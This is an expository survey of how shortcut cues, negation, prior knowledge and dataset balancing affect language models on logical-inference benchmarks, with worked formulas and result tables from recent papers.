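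4. If both are still "unknown", ask whether the context entails each one, yes or no. Accept a definite answer only if exactly one reply is "yes".
5. If both answers are definite but contradict each other, ask the model to choose between them.

Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude. The method needed four to five model calls per question on average, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the original question as often would have helped as much. With the method, Claude also wrongly gave definite answers to 21 of the 69 questions whose correct answer was "unknown", up from 13.

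Consistency under negation is not a good measure by itself, because a model that always answers "unknown" is perfectly consistent. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, asked small models whether a context entails a statement H and whether it entails the negation of H. From the probabilities of a "yes" to each, they calculated

contradiction = max(0, p(H) + p(¬H) − 1).

A model that gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.1 has a contradiction score of zero but gives the user no useful answer. Qwen2.5-3B had an average contradiction score of only 0.025 on FOLIO, but it gave a definite answer to just 7.4% of the questions. TinyLlama gave a definite answer to 79.4% and contradicted itself to some degree on every question. About two thirds of the questions have a definite answer, so Qwen2.5-3B gave one far too rarely and TinyLlama too often.

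Models don't always overuse "unknown". In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), most of the models tested rarely answered "undetermined" on any pattern of reasoning. Negation also causes problems outside entailment tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on prompts and their negated versions. Each negated prompt called for a different answer from the original, but the models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model.

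Clear instructions about what "not" means can make a large difference for strong models. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) generated problems with circular rules, such as "Ada attends if Ben does not" and "Ben attends if Ada does not". Under one standard interpretation, whether Ada attends is undefined. Under another, a statement is true if it holds in at least one consistent outcome, so "Ada attends" is true because the rules allow one outcome in which only Ada attends and another in which only Ben does. When the prompt named the interpretation, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all the main test questions correctly.

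Weaker models often gave a definite answer where the correct one was "undefined". Llama 3 8B did so 74% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 32B 71%. DeepSeek's written reasoning on these questions reached "undefined" 80% of the time, but it often failed to select the matching option.

Bao and colleagues also show that a model can get the right answer by ignoring the difficult part of a problem. Some loops of rules have no consistent outcome. A statement that depends on such a loop counts as true if it only has to hold in every consistent outcome, since there are none, but not if it has to hold in at least one. Two open models got 23 and 25 of 30 such questions right under the first interpretation, where the correct answer was "yes". Under the second, where the correct answer was "no", they got only 3 and 2 right on the same 30 sets of rules.

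### Extra rules, length and order

Zheng and colleagues added as many as 20 rules that share words with the problem but don't affect its answer. However many rules are added, each answer occurs equally often, so the number of extra rules doesn't help predict the answer.

| Model | No extra rules | 20 extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
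| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% |

The 20 rules added about 600 tokens to each problem. To test whether the extra length lowered accuracy, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of irrelevant filler to the original problems instead. Qwen3-32B still scored 75.7%, so the related rules, not the length, lowered its accuracy. These accuracy figures don't show whether extra rules push a model towards a particular answer, which would require counting how often it gives each answer at each number of rules.

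Bao and colleagues found that neither the length of the chain of rules nor the number of supporting conditions consistently affected the accuracy of the three open models they tested. But changing the order of the rules, which leaves the logic unchanged, altered these models' answers in 54% to 67% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

### Prior knowledge as a cue

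A language model may label a statement true because it memorized the statement in training, even if the context doesn't support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this by replacing what the context said with a random alternative. One question was whether George Bush is a politician from Texas. The original context said that he was the governor of Texas, and the altered one said only that he lived there.

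Each model was also asked, without any context, whether the statement was true. When a model answered that it was, the model was about twice as likely to wrongly label the altered context as entailing the statement (1.9 times as likely for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). A manual check found that 9.6% of the altered contexts did entail the statement, so not every entailment label was an error.

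McKenna and colleagues found that the models used a second cue, how common each phrase is. A specific phrase often entails a more general and common one, as "consists chiefly of" entails "contains". The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "true" when the context used the rarer phrase.

A hypothesis-only classifier may fail to reveal that language models can answer a benchmark's questions without the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained one on biomedical yes/no questions from the BioASQ benchmark, and it did no better than the majority baseline. But language models that saw the questions without the evidence retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. They could probably already answer many of the questions, which the small classifier could not have learned to do from its training questions.

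Knowledge can also lower a model's score. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about universities but 77.9% on problems with the same logical structures about mathematics. In one problem, the premise was that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the model had to judge whether no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). The correct answer was "unknown", but the model used the outside fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true". The scores of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro each varied by less than two points across the four topics.

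Designers can balance plausibility in the same way as other features. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They are balanced across four groups: valid or invalid, and believable or unbelievable. The competition scores systems by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences the answers. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score, while a content effect of 1 reduces the score by 41%.

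In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), models' answers matched logical validity 81.7% of the time on average and believability 56.2% of the time. Six models scored above 95% on validity. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step answers often showed the same bias toward believable conclusions as direct answers. In one case, a model called an invalid argument "a classic example" of a valid one, apparently because its conclusion was plausible.

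## What theory says balancing can and cannot remove

Designers usually balance a dataset for one or two features at a time. Several papers since 2021 examine whether a dataset could be free of all cues to the answer and whether that would be desirable.

### Tasks in which no single word predicts the answer

Gardner and colleagues assume that a competent reader wouldn't judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as a word, carries any information about the answer. If an entailment task were a competency problem, the answers to questions containing any given word would be split equally among true, false and unknown.

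People don't write such data, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show why. A writer thinks of an example from an unbiased supply with two equally common answers. If the example combines a certain word with the answer that seems less natural for it, the writer discards it with probability r and thinks of another. All examples with the word and the favoured answer survive, but only a share 1 − r of those with the other answer. Among the examples with the word, the favoured answer's share is therefore

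p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r).

This share is 50% for r = 0, 67% for r = 0.5 and 100% for r = 1. With three answers, and equal rejection of the two unfavoured ones, it is 1/(3 − 2r). In SNLI, "nobody" goes with "false" 93% of the time, as if writers had discarded about 96% of the examples that paired it with another answer. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the resulting data look similar, not that writers work this way.

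More data from the same writers doesn't reduce the bias, because p depends only on r. But it makes the bias easier to detect, because the z statistic from the test for proportions grows with the square root of the number of examples containing the word. If r = 0.1, p is 52.6%, and the expected z is 0.5 for 100 examples, 1.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to about 28,000 words in SNLI. Because they ran so many tests, they used a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. Many ordinary words exceeded it, including "for" and "to" among unknown questions and "there" among true ones. Far fewer exceeded it in a random sample of about a quarter of the data.

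They also gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model's probability for an answer was 8 to 15 points higher with the words that had the highest z for that answer than with those that had the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences could differ.

The theory also shows when two common remedies should work. Hiring more writers helps if their biases are unrelated and cancel out, but not if they share a bias, for instance from following the same instructions. Editing examples helps if the edits change the answer half the time, because the old answer then gives no information about the new one. This proof assumes that changes to words and changes to answers are independent, which Gardner and colleagues consider unrealistic for human edits.

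Two edited datasets nevertheless fit the prediction. For the median word in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, 43% of edits changed the answer, and almost all words in the edited questions passed the test. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the edited reviews had about as many links between words and answers as the originals.

### Easy to detect, hardly worth using

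DELTA_D has 128,000 questions for each answer. From the shares that Poulis and colleagues report, "not" occurs in about 191,600 questions, of which 35.0% are true. This gives

z = (0.350 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 191,600) ≈ 15,

which is far beyond chance. Yet a guesser who looks only for "not" gains less than two points of accuracy.

The formula treats the questions as independent, but each context in DELTA_D supplies between 3 and 18 of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports how such grouping affects the standard errors of model scores. Accounting for it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but increased it by only 10% on another reading test. A threefold increase would lower DELTA_D's z to about 5, which would still be a clear departure from balance. The correction could instead raise z, because every context has equal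 numbers of true, false and unknown questions, which makes the answers vary less than independent draws would.

The z statistic, which measures how certain a link is, can differ widely from a guesser's gain, which measures how useful the link is. The table compares DELTA_D with the earlier word counts from SNLI and the invented test of 300 questions.

| Cue | Questions with it | Share with the favoured answer | z | Guesser's gain |
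|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in DELTA_D | 191,600 | 35.0% | 15 | 1.9 points |
| "nobody" in SNLI | 592 | 93% | 31 | 0.4 points |
| "motion" in SNLI | 32 | 97% | 7.6 | 0.02 points |
| "not" in the invented test | 90 | 67% | 6.7 | 15 points |

The cue with the lowest z is by far the most useful. A dataset can also fail the test for thousands of words that are each almost useless to a classifier but together help it a great deal, as in SNLI. Designers therefore need to report the accuracy of a trained guesser as well as the results of single-feature tests.

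### Balanced words, unbalanced pairs

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* argues that balancing single words is not enough. Its example is a tiny training set for judging whether a phrase is positive or negative:

| Phrase | Answer |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each answer, so no single word predicts the answer. But a model can get all four phrases right by memorising the word pairs, without learning what "not" means. It may then call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess the answer for "good" alone.

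The obvious next step is to balance pairs as well. The paper illustrates the danger with XOR, a function of two digits whose value is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Adding four examples balances every pair:

| Original input | Answer | Added input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

Every pair of digits, such as "0 1", now occurs once with each answer. The paper concludes that no model could learn XOR from these data. This is too strong if the model can see the asterisk, because the simple rule that the asterisk reverses the answer still fits all eight rows. Balancing pairs removes everything a model could learn from two symbols but leaves what it could learn from three.

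In general, if a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, each complete text occurs equally often with each answer, and there is nothing left to learn. A logic benchmark with correct labels can't be balanced this completely, because the same context and question always have the same answer.

Fully balancing word pairs is also impractical. SNLI's 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs, but the dataset has only 550,000 examples. Most pairs never occur, and many others occur too rarely for a test to detect a link with the label.

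The paper leaves open whether some middle level of balance removes the shortcuts but leaves enough to learn from. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a generated task that comes close. A network has 2n points, arranged either in one large ring or in two separate rings of n points each, and the task is to decide whether two marked points are connected. The marked points are n steps apart if there is one ring, and in different rings if there are two. Every point has exactly two links, so counting a point's links doesn't help. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so a guesser has to combine at least n links to do better than chance.

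This task is a good test but poor training data. Small transformers needed many more training steps as n grew, and a 10-million-parameter model failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps for n = 7 or more. A similar model passed 80% after about 2,000 steps on ordinary random networks, where points with many links are usually connected. Abbe and colleagues proved for a variant of the ring task that a broad class of transformers can't learn it efficiently from the answers alone. In their experiments, training on suitable intermediate steps overcame the problem. Removing every simple cue can therefore also remove the partial successes that a model needs to start learning.

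### An arms race between datasets and models

Designers often remove cues by filtering out the examples that a model can predict. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* describes the result as an arms race. A larger model finds subtler correlations in the filtered data, designers filter again with that model, and the cycle repeats. If this continued with stronger and stronger models, only examples with no usable signal would remain.

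As evidence, the paper lists datasets that their designers had filtered with a model. Later models largely solved these datasets, often within a year or two. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, which asks how a described scene continues; from 47% to 93% on its successor, HellaSwag; and from 79% to 90% on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. The higher scores don't show whether larger models found subtler cues or became better at the task, because both would produce the same rise.

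The paper accepts that balancing can help models generalise by removing some cues, and objects only to the hope that it can remove them all.

Whether stronger models keep finding new shortcuts also depends on the balancing method. A filter removes only the shortcuts its own model can detect, so a stronger model may find more. If a designer instead draws equal numbers of each answer from every context, any shortcuts that remain must involve the question.

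### Whether default assumptions are useful

The paper's boldest claim is that full balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Most texts leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. Some contexts override these defaults, but a reader without them would understand very little. On this view, balancing a dataset until "gift" no longer predicts happiness would prevent a model from learning a useful default.

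This argument is partly right for everyday inference, because the labels record what a person would conclude, and people rely on defaults. When a classifier guesses from the question alone that "Mr. Falls" is sentient and "the campaign" is not, it is using real knowledge. But the argument doesn't cover links that exist only because of how people wrote the data. Cats are common in SNLI's false questions because many of the photographs showed dogs, so a model that learns this link learns nothing about cats. The paper itself calls this link an artefact. It also makes an exception for social stereotypes, which designers may have good reason to remove.

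The objection also concerns training data. A model can learn about gifts and elephants from other text, so a balanced test doesn't remove this knowledge. The test only measures whether the model can set aside a default assumption when the context requires it.

The claim fails for closed logical problems because the context alone determines the answer. Poulis and colleagues used nonsensical sentences so that background knowledge would be irrelevant. If the context doesn't settle a question, the correct answer is "unknown", so no default is needed. "Questions with 80 rules are usually true" is an accurate default for Zhang and colleagues' rules-first data, but it describes the generator and can fail on data from another one. Such a rule might still be useful to a system that has to answer before it can finish a proof, but there is no reason for a reasoning benchmark to reward it.

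The paper also suggests letting models abstain when they are unsure. An entailment benchmark would need an abstain option separate from "unknown".

### What it costs to balance several features

For generated data, the cost of balancing by deletion is easy to calculate. Suppose a designer wants N examples, a share q of which have a certain feature value, such as 80 rules. Among examples with this value, the more common of two answers has a share p. Balance requires qN/2 examples with the value and the rarer answer. If the program generates kN examples, it produces kqN(1 − p) of these. Setting the two equal gives

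k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

How common the value is doesn't matter, because q cancels out. Only p does, and the cost rises sharply as p approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost for one, two and three features in their rules-first data:

| Features held fixed | Share provable, p | k from the formula | k as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
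| 15 facts, the same branching factor, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 | 55.6 |

For their 560,000 examples, the last row would require generating about 31 million. These figures are lower limits, because each row covers only one combination of values and the most lopsided combination determines how many examples must be generated for the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential and conclude that removing many features jointly is infeasible. Three points along one path are weak evidence for an exact growth rate, but the trend is plausible because each added feature makes the answer easier to predict.

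The formula applies only to a program that generates one random question per context and deletes the surplus. Taking one provable and one unprovable question from the same context requires fewer contexts. Every SimpleLogic context has a provable question, because it has at least one fact. Let u be the share of contexts that also have an unprovable question. Each of these contexts supplies two examples, so this method needs 1/(2u) contexts per example.

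The share u is at least 1 − p, because the average share of unprovable questions can't exceed the share of contexts that have at least one. The same-context method therefore never needs more contexts per example than deletion, and it can need far fewer. If every context with 80 rules had 28 provable predicates and 2 unprovable ones, deletion would require 7.5 contexts per example and the same-context method only half a context. The same-context method would also balance every other feature of the context without using more contexts.

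This answers much, but not all, of Zhang and colleagues' objection. If the designer also wants equal numbers at each reasoning depth, fewer contexts are usable and balancing becomes harder again. Features that combine the question with the context also remain.

Adding near-copies with opposite answers weakens some of these combined features. Vompa and Tammet give a theoretical reason why this should discourage simple shortcuts. Suppose a model scores each example with a weighted sum of its features. If two examples differ by a small distance δ, their scores can differ by at most δ times the size of the weight vector. Giving them clearly different scores therefore requires large weights, which standard training methods penalise. The argument covers only weighted sums, and Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complex models may still find other cues.

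### Links that are not spurious

Gardner and colleagues treat every link between a single word and the answer as spurious. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that such links also arise when the writer has no bias. Suppose 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews contain a negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing" or "the pizza wasn't delicious". Negation then carries no information about the answer. But positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive reviews and only 10% of negative ones, so "delicious" is a strong cue.

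Removing this cue while keeping negation uninformative would require half of all reviews to contain a negation, which would be very odd language. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so data in which no word predicts the answer would be extremely rare. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation alone can't show that a link is spurious. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether changing the feature should change the answer.

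*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* expresses this judgement as two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's answer would change if the feature changed. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the given answer. In a sentiment task, a film director's name scores low on both. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency for the answer "false".

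This distinction affects what balancing can achieve. The paper reports experiments in which RoBERTa was trained on subsets of MNLI where each answer was equally common. In one experiment, the training examples either all ended in "!!" or all lacked it, and the model did about equally well on both kinds, whichever it had trained on. In another, the training examples had either high or low word overlap between context and question. A model trained on high overlap did badly on low overlap, especially on true questions, although overlap had not predicted the answer in its training data. True questions with little overlap often require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, and the model had seen few examples that required it.

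Balancing can thus teach a model to ignore an irrelevant feature. When a feature matters, balancing removes the reward for relying on that feature alone, but the model still has to learn how the feature combines with others.

These objections apply less to closed logical problems, where a designer can freely choose unnatural proportions. Negating half of all statements would be odd in restaurant reviews but is harmless in generated contexts, because the benchmark is not meant to reflect how often people use negation.

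### Balanced training sets and balanced test sets

A balanced training set affects what a model learns, while a balanced test set affects what its score means. The guarantees differ.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied the first case with pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and the colour of a strip of noise at the top of the picture predicted the answer in the original training data. They tested the models on pictures without such links and also measured accuracy on the worst-performing group.

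| Training data | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour predicts the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced for colour | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced for colour, but a second cue remains | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced for a hidden factor that affects colour | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when colour was the only cue but failed when the position of a small cross also predicted the answer. It also failed when the colour depended on both the answer and a hidden factor, because balancing the hidden factor left one colour occurring with only one answer. Schrouff and colleagues proved more generally that balanced data need not resemble data in which the unwanted link never existed. To predict whether balancing will work, a designer has to know how the features arise.

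A balanced test set gives a firmer but narrower guarantee: a model relying only on the balanced feature will score no better than chance. It doesn't show whether a model uses the feature some of the time. For example, two models that solve 80% of true/false questions by reasoning could both score about 90% overall, even if one guesses at random on the remaining questions and the other follows a shortcut based on the balanced feature.

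| Test questions | Random guesses | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut right on 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Shortcut right on 50% (balanced) | 90% | 90% |
| Only those where the shortcut is right | 90% | 100% |
| Only those where the shortcut is wrong | 90% | 80% |

On the balanced test, the shortcut no longer raises accuracy, but the two models have the same score. They differ only in the separate results in the last two rows.

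HANS is a real example, with an even split between pairs with and without entailment. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, BERT's average accuracy on it was about 56%, which a model guessing almost at random could also get. BERT's bias towards answering "true" is visible only in the separate results, 99.2% on pairs with entailment and 12.9% on pairs without.

A gap between groups does not prove a shortcut either, because one group may be harder. On ordinary MNLI pairs with high overlap, the same BERT model scored 96.4% on those with entailment and 82.5% on those without. Many of the HANS pairs without entailment require understanding passive sentences or words such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so some of BERT's failures there may come from unfamiliar grammar.

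Only a benchmark's test set affects language models that answer without training on the benchmark, and a test set is much faster to balance than a training set. In the worst case in Zhang and colleagues' table, 1,000 test questions would require generating about 56,000 problems. At the speed they reported, this would take about 12 minutes, compared with more than four days for their full training set. But a test of 1,000 questions is too small to contain every combination of features in equal numbers, so a designer still has to choose which ones to balance.
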